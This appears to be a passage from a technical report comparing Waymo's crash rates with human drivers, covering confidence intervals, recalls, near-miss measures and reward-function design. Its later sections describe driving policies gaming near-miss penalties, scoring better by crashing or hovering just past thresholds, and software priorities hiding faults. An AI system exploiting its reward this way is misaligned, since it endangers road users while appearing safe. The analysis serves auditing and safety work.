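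As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68 percent of the reportable crashes, 42 percent of those that might have been reportable and 16 percent of the rest. They concluded that their count was conservative. But these percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted, so the count may be about right. The difference matters little, because raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would raise its crash rate by only 13 percent.

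Waymo's driverless cars drove 49.96 million miles and had 64 of the 159 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 0.28 per million miles, 81 percent lower than the human rate of 1.49.

The overall human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drove the most miles, but Waymo drove few of its miles in Los Angeles. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84, and Waymo's reduction relative to the human rate becomes 67 percent.

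### What 64 crashes can establish

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number of λ, the probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The standard deviation is the square root of λ. For a count of 64 it is about 8, so a rough 95 percent interval is 64 ± 1.96 × 8, or 48 to 80. The exact method gives 49.3 to 81.7. If the expected number were 49.3, 64 or more crashes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 81.7, 64 or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing the exact limits by the mileage gives 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. The human count exceeds 900,000, so chance hardly affects the human rate, and the interval for the reduction is about 60 to 76 percent.

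The same calculation for each area shows how quickly the evidence thins out:

| Area | Driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 |
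| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 |

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent above the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4 percent, apparently because of rounding. Neither figure is reliable, because there were so few crashes that one fewer would have put Waymo 48 percent below human drivers and one more would have put it 55 percent above. The true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

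Of the other three cities, San Francisco has the smallest reduction, 35 percent, with an interval of 4 to 58 percent. This is probably partly because many minor crashes by human drivers there never reached the state database. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate, but its rate for the remaining crashes, mostly without injury, was 1.25 per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.12. The human rate for such crashes in Phoenix was 3.28, and Bay Area drivers are unlikely to have so many fewer.

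### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison by crash type in 2025, when the driverless fleet had covered 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues took their Waymo mileage from that paper, so their outside study relies on the company for both mileage and crash descriptions. They list the Waymo paper's results among those consistent with their own. Waymo's previous study, covering 7.1 million miles, found a crash rate 55 percent below that of human drivers.

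Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, on surface streets in five areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
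| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The reduction in the last row is based on very few crashes. The published percentages imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent. Waymo takes this outcome from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90 percent.

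The airbag rows don't depend on anyone's judgment about what a reasonable person would report. Waymo does not correct them for unreported crashes, because there is no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. Any missing from the human records would make Waymo's reduction look smaller than it is. Airbags also deploy in empty cars, which Waymo cites in response to the objection that its injury rate is low partly because its cars often carry nobody.

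Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the insurance institute's smaller sample, the Waymo car was usually the one in front in these crashes.

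### Where the two comparisons disagree

The overall reductions in injury crashes, 81 and 82 percent, look like close agreement, but the two studies reach them with very different numbers. All rates in this table are injury crashes per million miles:

| Area | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo / human | Reduction | Waymo's figures: Waymo / human | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% |
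| San Francisco | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% |
| All areas | 0.28 / 1.49 | 81% | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rates for its own cars are more than twice as high as those in the outside study by Teoh and colleagues, partly because Waymo counts every alleged injury and the study left out crashes judged too minor to report. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's figures are less favourable to the company than the study's. The differences could be due to chance, since the study has only 7 injury crashes in Phoenix, 5 in San Francisco and 2 in Los Angeles.

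Chance cannot explain the gap between the human rates for San Francisco. Waymo multiplies the police-reported rate by 1.47 (1/0.68) to allow for unreported injuries. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, matching the human rate to the places where Waymo drives multiplied it by 1.38. Together these two adjustments explain a factor of 2. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area.

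The choice of human crash rate for San Francisco affects the overall result because the city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's calculation expects of human drivers. Replacing Waymo's human rate there with the one from Teoh and colleagues, corrected only for unreported injuries, lowers the estimated reduction from 90 to 64 percent in San Francisco and from 82 to 71 percent overall. Most of the estimated benefit remains, even though this replacement is pessimistic, since Waymo drives in the denser parts of the region.

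### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a record that doesn't depend on the police or on operators' crash reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo staff, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Liability claims also reflect fault, at least roughly, because someone has to hold the insured party responsible.

Waymo summarises two such studies. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, its cars had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. In the second, over 25 million miles, they had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for bodily injury. So the newer human-driven cars had roughly a fifth fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven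 cars overall, but vehicle age explains little of Waymo's advantage.

The claims studies support the crash counts with different data, but Waymo, which operates the cars, took part in them too. The larger study also covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

### Other operators and outside critics

Teoh and colleagues also found 50 crashes for Cruise that were or may have been reportable, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies combined, but they had no mileage data to calculate crash rates. Of Cruise's 50 crashes, 41 happened without a human driver. They thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 9 of these 41, or 22 percent, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

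Cruise stopped operating driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The crash ended the programme before anyone outside the company could say how the cars' crash rate compared with that of human drivers.

Independent criticism of Waymo's figures is scarce. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that the software and vehicles keep changing, so past miles may come from a different system than the one now on the road. He also points out that remote staff help the cars, and thinks robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand. IIHS president David Harkey accepts the comparison, calling Waymo's cars safer "on a limited scale", but says the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.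 IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

### Deaths and the rule of three

The smaller insurance study found no bodily-injury claims in 3.8 million miles, which shows with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 0.79 claims per million miles. This limit comes from the rule of three. If claims follow a Poisson distribution with a true rate of r per mile, the probability of no claims in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate after N miles without a claim is therefore about 3/N.

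Applied to deaths, the rule shows why they are so hard to compare. To establish that a fleet's rate is below the national 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it would have to drive

3 / (1.2 / 100 million) = 250 million miles

without a death. One death would raise the requirement to 395 million miles, and two would raise it to 525 million.

Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles, which it says is still too few to compare deaths alone. Its summary counts deaths together with serious injuries, and that category has about 3 crashes, so at most about 3 were fatal, apart from any still marked as unknown.

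The national rate is also a poor match. In the insurance institute's data, which exclude freeways and count drivers in fatal crashes rather than deaths, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A driving system would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate. At the human rate, about 6 fatal crashes would be expected in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo drove.

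A test that requires 250 million miles without a death can easily fail a system that deserves to pass. A fleet with half the national death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 percent chance of having none, so a regulator using this test would reject it nearly four times out of five. The 22 percent is the test's statistical power for such a fleet, meaning the probability that it detects a difference that really exists.

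### One average over many software versions

These calculations treat the fleet as a single driver with constant skill, but Waymo keeps updating its software, and more than four fifths of its 271.3 million miles were driven after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied.

Splitting the miles by version soon leaves too few crashes to compare them reliably. In the institute's data, Waymo's rate fell by a third, from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But these rates come from only 16 and 47 crashes, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five if the driving had stayed the same. The mix of cities also changed between the two years.

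Waymo defends pooling miles across software versions by noting that researchers who study automatic emergency braking also group systems from several manufacturers, and that its recent miles outnumber the old ones. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the fleet has avoided so far, but it gives less assurance about the safety of a car running last week's software.

Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles at 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a new release doubles the rate. After another 10 million miles, the pooled rate has risen only to 0.70. The new release alone has had about 13 injury crashes, compared with about 7 expected under the old software, which is just enough to rule out the old rate at the 95 percent level. Ten million miles would be too few to detect a doubling in serious-injury crashes, because Waymo has had only about one per 90 million miles.

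An update can also introduce a fault that doesn't show up in crash rates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes one. Waymo's software is designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and they drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It installed a fix in November 2025, but a year later NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

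### The closed freeway lanes

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, although the company's published injury rate was 82 percent below the human rate. The problem had started in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April in which Waymo cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. According to Sataua, passenger rides gradually resumed from late July.

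Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the next day another car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them on 11 November. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets and later recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

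Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in these incidents, so they would not have raised its crash rate. Its published comparison also leaves out freeways. Even if it had included freeways and one of the cars had injured a worker, the number of injury crashes would have risen from about 183 to 184.

The recall documents list at least 24 incidents, and the absence of collisions is weak evidence that they were harmless. By the rule of three, 24 incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12 percent per incident. The true uncertainty is larger because several cars entered the same closure on the same day, so those incidents are not independent.

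An average also doesn't show who is at risk. A road worker inside a closure is no safer because Waymo has a good record at intersections, and the danger to that worker came from a known fault that had returned after a recall. The ban and the 82 percent figure can both be right, because the regulator was judging one kind of situation and the company's figure covers all surface-street driving.

### From the crash record back to the objective

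A low crash rate does not show that a driving system has a sensible objective. Waymo's rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles is one per 1.26 million km. Suppose its policy were the best one under some reward function, with parking as an alternative. Driving at that crash rate must then score at least as high as parking, so the function's indifference point can be no stricter than 1.26 million km per collision, but it could be far more lenient. The LeTS-Drive function, whose indifference point is about 1 km per collision, meets this condition, and so do the seven functions that rank a crash above staying parked.

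A low crash rate therefore rules out only objectives that are too strict to let the car drive. It also indicates that something makes the system avoid crashes, but this could equally be the reward function, training on careful human drivers, or a hand-written rule that overrides the learned policy.

The operator's limits on where the cars go further weaken the inference. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. According to the report, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather limits and update its maps. Keeping cars away from floods can lower the crash rate without changing how the software trades off the risk of a flooded lane against a delay. The freeway suspension has the same effect. A lenient reward function causes harm when a car should refuse to drive,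 but here the company makes much of that decision, so the fleet's crash record may never show what the policy would have chosen.

Remote staff have a similar effect. Waymo answers Reimer's point by citing an outside audit of its remote assistance, which it says meets industry best practice. A system that asks for help when unsure may well be safer for passengers, but to infer its objective from the crash record, an auditor would need to know how often remote staff's advice changed what the car did.

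The recall reports reveal more about the objective than the crash rates do, because they describe what the software prioritised. Waymo attributes the construction-zone entries to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to failing to recognise the zone, or to both. A wrong priority is a fault in the objective, in the broad sense of what the system tries to achieve, whereas a car that doesn't recognise the zone can fail even with a perfect objective. The first remedy changed the priorities, the recognition of construction zones, the car's speed and the use of remote assistance all at once, so when cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, an outsider could not tell which of these changes had been inadequate.

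The school-bus fault is more revealing. The features that kept cars from blocking buses had been in the software before August 2025, and Waymo's fix stopped them from taking precedence over waiting for the bus. So the wrong priority had apparently been there all along, but the driving record gave no sign of it until a change in prediction led the software to classify the cars as being in the way. The report does not specify whether a learned model or a hand-written rule set the priority, but either could hide such a fault.

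A high crash rate would be just as ambiguous, because weak training, bad sensors or a harder route can cause it even when the reward function is sound. To isolate the reward function's effect, an operator could compare two versions of a system that differ only in that function, using the same routes, weather limits and remote support. Crashes are too rare on the road for this comparison, so most of it would have to run in simulation.

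Auditors can start with less work by examining particular failures. In the school-bus cases and many of the closed-lane cases, the car kept going when it should have waited or turned away. An auditor with access to the objective could score both choices directly. For the school bus, the auditor would compare the score for waiting until the lights stop flashing with the score for driving past, then repeat the comparison with a false input indicating that the car is blocking the bus.

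## Near misses as a reference point

Even in a fleet as large as Waymo's, serious crashes are too rare to compare one software version with another. Near misses happen far more often, so a difference in driving can be detected sooner. The 100-Car study, run by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), counted 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 lesser incidents in a year of recordings from 100 instrumented cars. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, chance could easily change the crash count by 24 percent in either direction, but the near-crash count by only 7 percent.

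This precision helps only if fewer near misses also mean fewer crashes. That seems roughly true on average for human drivers, but it is less certain for any single type of crash, and least certain for a machine trained to avoid near misses.

### Three measures of closeness

Time to collision (TTC) is how long two road users have until they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction:

TTC = gap / closing speed

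A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. Researchers commonly treat a TTC of 1.5 seconds or less as a serious conflict, according to *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026). *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark for AI driving decisions, sets the limits at 1.0 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event.

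Post-encroachment time (PET) is a suitable measure when two road users' paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian clears that point 0.8 seconds before a car reaches it, the PET is 0.8 seconds. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) class a PET below 1 second as aggressive driving.

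Hard braking is the easiest sign of a near miss to record because it requires no data on other road users. Google's researchers count any deceleration above 3 m/s² as hard braking (Arora and Li, 2026, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*). The 100-Car study's software flagged braking at 0.76 g, or about 7.5 m/s².

These measures can give different results for the same event. In the 20-metre case, a driver who brakes at once needs 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is not hard braking under either definition. A driver who takes a second to react has 10 metres left and needs 5 m/s², which is hard braking under Google's definition but not the 100-Car study's. TTC also doesn't measure severity. A car rolling at 1 metre per second towards a wall 2 metres away also has a TTC of 2 seconds, but would hit the wall at walking pace.

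### How researchers count human near misses

Naturalistic driving studies put cameras and sensors in volunteers' own cars, and relying on volunteers introduces bias. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) describe the 100-Car procedure in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. When a sensor reading crossed a set limit, the software saved the 60 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, and trained reviewers watched the video. They recorded a near-crash if anyone involved had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre that approached the vehicle's limits.

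For SHRP 2, researchers ran a dozen such triggers on 5.5 million trip files and checked the results by hand. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* reports more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes in over 32 million miles of driving.

Dash cameras record more driving. Streetsblog USA's *Why Pedestrian Unfriendly Cities Have Fewer Car Crashes Per Mile* (2022) reports on 278 million miles recorded by Nexar cameras in 11 US cities. Fleets also use dash cameras, and Ontario Trucking Association's *Behaviour Drives Truck Crash Risk* cites a figure from Motive, which sells them. Telematics, the third source, supplies the hard-braking counts.

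| Source | Crashes | Near misses | Near misses per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car study | 69 | 761 | 11 |
| SHRP 2, smaller count | 1,549 | 2,705 | 1.7 |
| SHRP 2, larger count | 1,900 | 6,900 | 3.6 |
| Nexar, 11 cities | 4,584 | 42,724 | 9.3 |
| Motive, truck fleets | Not given | Not given | 7 |

In simulated tests of automated cars, near misses outnumber crashes a thousand to one, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). So there is no general ratio for converting near misses to crashes. Much of the variation in the ratio must come from differing definitions. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* points out that observers can differ greatly over how severe a near-crash was, since there is no impact or damage to measure.

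Cameras may also miss events. In *Refinements in Benchmarking for Vulnerable Road User Collisions*, Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano expected Nexar's New York recordings to contain more pedestrian collisions per mile than police records, because cameras should catch minor ones. The recordings contained 0.27 per million miles, compared with 0.90 in police reports. Differences in where people drove may explain some of the gap, but if a system can fail to detect a collision, it can presumably fail to detect a near miss too.

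### Whether near misses predict crashes

Guo, Klauer and colleagues tested the link between near-crashes and crashes on the 100-Car data. In their model, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected number of crashes by 1.23, so a driver with five near-crashes would be expected to have nearly three times as many crashes as a driver with none. Some of this association may exist because people who drive more have more crashes and more near-crashes.

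They also found that the ratio of near-crashes to crashes changes with traffic density, road alignment and road surface, so near misses can give a wrong estimate of how much a condition raises crash risk. Suppose ice raises crashes from 1 to 3 per million miles but near misses only from 10 to 15. Ice then triples the crash risk, but an estimate based on near misses would put the increase at only half. In the 100-Car data, adding near-crashes to crashes always made a risk factor look less dangerous than crashes alone did. The researchers consider this acceptable for finding risk factors, because any factor that is still detected is at least as dangerous as it looks.

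A more awkward result concerns whether drivers reacted:

| Event | Driver reacted | Driver did not react |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 45 | 23 |
| All near-crashes | 723 | 37 |
| Crashes in conflicts with the vehicle ahead | 5 | 9 |
| Near-crashes in conflicts with the vehicle ahead | 377 | 0 |

Near-crashes with the vehicle ahead are almost by definition the cases where the driver looked up in time. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, analysed the same data with different statistics and found a severe mismatch between crashes and near-crashes in which the instrumented car was behind. Guo, Klauer and colleagues do not see the missing reactions as an obstacle, because they wanted to study risk factors and a reaction is not a risk factor. The missing reactions are an obstacle to checking a driving system, because a system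 that sometimes fails to detect a stopped lorry will hit it without braking, and may have no near misses of that kind beforehand.

Recent work supports using near misses, with similar limits. In *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), reviewers rated the severity of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes. These were useful for modelling moderate- and high-severity events, but the study leaves the most extreme crashes to future research.

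Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, show how a total can mislead. In SHRP 2, there were about 115 near-crashes for each severe crash when the driver ran into the vehicle ahead, but only 16 when a vehicle turned across another's path. Take a fleet of human drivers with 10 severe crashes of each type, and a driving system that halves the rear-end events but doubles the turning ones:

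| | Human drivers | Driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end near-crashes | 1,150 | 575 |
| Turning near-crashes | 160 | 320 |
| All near-crashes | 1,310 | 895 |
| Severe crashes | 20 | 25 |

Near-crashes fall by 32 percent, but severe crashes rise by 25 percent. Weighting each type by its own ratio corrects this if the human ratios also hold for the system. Bärgman and colleagues warn that these ratios may not hold, and that a system could even prevent near-crashes while causing more severe crashes.

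*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, compared ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with hard braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's in-car software, in September 2025. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile, after adjustment for road type, lanes and ramps.

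However, the link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California. The researchers illustrate the method with a California freeway merge that has about 70 times the average freeway rate of hard braking and a crash every six weeks. Under the same assumption about logarithms, 70 times as much hard braking is associated with only 9 percent more crashes in the California model, while a ramp is associated with about 3.5 times the crash rate.

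Arora and Li, who took part in the study, say that it doesn't support conclusions about how risky a driving behaviour is independent of location. An audit of a driving policy needs such conclusions. A road where everyone brakes hard is probably dangerous, but a driver who brakes hard more often than others on the same road might be inattentive or unusually alert.

Near-collision rates also may not track road deaths. In the Nexar data, the 11 cities rank similarly for collisions and near-collisions per mile, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But San Francisco had more than ten times as many near-collisions per mile as San Diego, and only 3.4 road deaths per 100,000 residents in 2020, compared with San Diego's 12.7. People in San Diego may well drive more, which would raise its deaths per resident, but slow, crowded streets also produce many close calls that are very unlikely to kill anyone.

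### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Researchers can estimate crash rates from how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to a crash, instead of multiplying near misses by a fixed ratio. Hydrologists use the same idea, extreme value theory, to estimate floods larger than any on record. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with applying it in 2006 to post-encroachment times and right-angle crashes at intersections. The method needs no crash data, but it assumes that the pattern among near misses continues smoothly to the point of collision.

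In the common version, the researcher takes the lowest TTC in each encounter and keeps those below a threshold u. A standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, describes how far they fall below it. A crash corresponds to a TTC of zero, so the probability that one of these near misses is a crash is

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets how spread out the values are and ξ sets the shape of the tail. With u = 1.5 seconds, σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2, the probability is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. Ten thousand such near misses a year would imply about ten crashes.

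The estimated crash probability is very sensitive to ξ. It falls to 1 in 65,536 at ξ = −0.25. At ξ = −0.27, the curve ends before it reaches zero, so crashes are impossible under the model. Near misses alone may not be enough to tell these values of ξ apart.

Liu, Prato and Markkula tried the method on five signalised junctions in Leeds. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times with a standard rule-based driver model and five times with a model learned from recorded traffic. Near misses from the rule-based model gave crash predictions that were zero or statistically invalid, perhaps because they had not tuned the model to the junctions. With the learned model, they fitted each hour separately and averaged the predictions, which fell within the 95 percent interval around the real crash rate at all five junctions. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, the predictions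 fell within the interval at only three junctions. For one junction with one crash a year, averaging predicted 1.79 crashes a year and pooling predicted 0.01.

This test is easy to pass. Each junction had between one and eight crashes in three years, and the intervals are so wide that guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have passed at all five. The published formula scales the probability only by time, but a probability fitted to near misses should apparently also be multiplied by the number of near misses, which would raise the predictions.

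The study gives one good reason to prefer simulated near misses to simulated crashes. The learned model's simulated crashes implied 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that actually had 2.67. Its training data contained many close encounters but few or no crashes, so it had little data on how people crash.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to sensor data from automated cars. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anis and colleagues that used it to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The smoothness assumption still needs checking for this kind of data. If most crashes happen because the driver or the software did not react at all, they may not fit the curve for near misses.

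### Near-miss penalties in reward functions

A reward function that penalises only collisions gives the optimiser no information about the seconds before them, so designers sometimes add a penalty for a low time to collision (TTC) or a short following distance. These penalties can speed up learning, but they also create new ways to score well.

TTC misses many dangerous situations. Under the formula in AgentDrive, it is finite only while the car behind is faster. A car that follows 5 metres behind another, both at 30 metres per second, has no finite TTC and incurs no penalty. If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the one behind takes a second to respond, by then the gap is 2 metres and closing at 6 metres per second, so the TTC is a third of a second.

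A time-to-collision (TTC) penalty applied at every time step can make crashing score better than avoiding the crash, just as a penalty for waiting can make driving into an obstacle score better than waiting. Suppose a car loses 1 point for each tenth of a second with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and is 15 metres from a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. If it doesn't brake, it crashes after 15 steps and loses 15 points plus the collision penalty. If it brakes steadily and stops a metre short, its TTC is below the limit for 26 steps, so it loses 26 points. Leaving other rewards aside, the crash scores higher if the collision penalty is less than 11 points.

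*Balancing Progress and Safety* avoids the tailgating problem by measuring clearance in both directions:

penalty = [((|dx| − cx)/rx)^Px + ((|dy| − cy)/ry)^Py + 1]^(−P)

Here dx and dy are the distances to the other vehicle along and across the road, cx and cy are the distances at which the two would touch, and rx and ry are the clearances the designer wants. The exponents set the shape of the penalty, which is 1 at contact and falls towards zero as clearance grows. One version uses fixed clearances, so it penalises tailgating even when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed. Another adjusts the clearances for speed and acceleration.

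Even a well-made penalty can lead the optimiser to stay just outside the limit. A policy whose time to collision never drops below 1.6 seconds has no near misses at a threshold of 1.5 seconds, but it may spend far more time at 1.6 seconds than any person would. Extreme value theory then fails as well, because training has cut off the tail of the time-to-collision distribution that the method extrapolates.

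A driving system can also be cautious in some situations and crash often in others. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test track, and gave it the true positions of all other road users. It over-reacted to 81 percent of the cars that cut in front of it, and at crosswalks it usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had cleared its path. It had no collisions in either test, but it hit pedestrians who crossed away from crosswalks in 79 percent of cases. In simulated traffic it crashed once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An auditor who looked only at its post-encroachment times at crosswalks would have judged it safer than most human drivers.

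Near misses may be more useful as training examples than as a penalty because, unlike crashes, they include a successful escape. University of Michigan Engineering reports that training on both crashes and near misses improved an automated vehicle's safety performance by 90 percent.

### The same threshold for a person and a machine

A TTC of 1.5 seconds leaves a slow driver much less room than a fast one. If a car closes at v metres per second and starts braking after a reaction time r, the deceleration it needs is

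v / (2 × (TTC − r))

Suppose a person takes 1 second to react and a machine takes 0.2 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds, the person must brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is about as much as good tyres can manage on a dry road, while the machine must brake at only 3.8 m/s². The machine would not have to brake as hard as the person until the TTC fell to 0.7 seconds.

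Some researchers therefore use separate thresholds. *Exploring the impact of traffic signal control and connected and automated vehicles* (2024) counts a conflict at 1.5 seconds for human drivers and at 0.5 seconds for automated cars. On the assumptions above, the two thresholds would be equivalent only if the automated car reacted instantly. Separate thresholds also produce part of the result themselves, because replacing people with automated cars would lower the number of conflicts even if the cars drove the same way.

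A car's quick reaction doesn't help everyone around it. When the car brakes late and hard, the driver behind still needs a second to respond, and a pedestrian ahead can't know that it will stop. A developer should therefore have to justify any lower threshold with evidence from the system's actual braking.

Near-miss rates can also make a machine look safer than it is if it keeps wide margins. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) found that automated cars following human drivers kept larger safety margins than people did. Fewer near misses may then reflect more cautious driving, with no change in the failures that cause the system's crashes.

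Thresholds can also depend on the situation. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) rates an encounter by how rarely road users come that close in the same circumstances. Liu, Wang and colleagues grade cut-ins by how hard a driver must brake to avoid a crash, using 11,701 recorded cases to see how hard people brake. If a driving system has to brake harder than almost anyone does, that is a warning sign for it too, regardless of how fast it reacts.

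### What near misses can check in a reward function

Crash rates help set the size of a collision penalty. Near misses can be used to test how a reward function ranks drives that end without a crash, as nearly all do.

A car waiting to turn left across traffic can take a tight gap now, with a post-encroachment time of 0.8 seconds, or wait 6 seconds for a comfortable one. If the reward function gives 1 point per second saved and deducts 100 for a collision, the tight gap scores higher unless it adds more than 6 percentage points to the risk of a crash. Recordings of human drivers at similar junctions show how often people accept a gap that tight. If almost all of them wait, the function gives too little weight to safety margins. Crash records can't show this because they don't include the gaps that drivers turned down.

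Raising the collision penalty may not fix the problem. If the simulator's oncoming cars always behave predictably, the tight gap might never lead to a crash. Taking the gap then adds no risk in the simulator, and the policy will take it whether the penalty is 100 points or 1.8 billion. The reward function could have an indifference point stricter than any human crash rate and still produce a car that cuts in front of people. An auditor can find this fault by comparing the gaps the policy accepts with those people accept. The designer can then add a penalty for tight gaps or make the simulated drivers less predictable.

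## Models of a competent human driver in a single situation

Crash rates and near-miss counts summarize many drives. To judge how a driving system handles a single emergency, an auditor can compare it with a reference driver model, which simulates how an attentive, competent person would respond to the same emergency. The system should avoid any crash that the model avoids, but the auditor may excuse a crash if the model crashes too.

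### From the first sign of danger to a standstill

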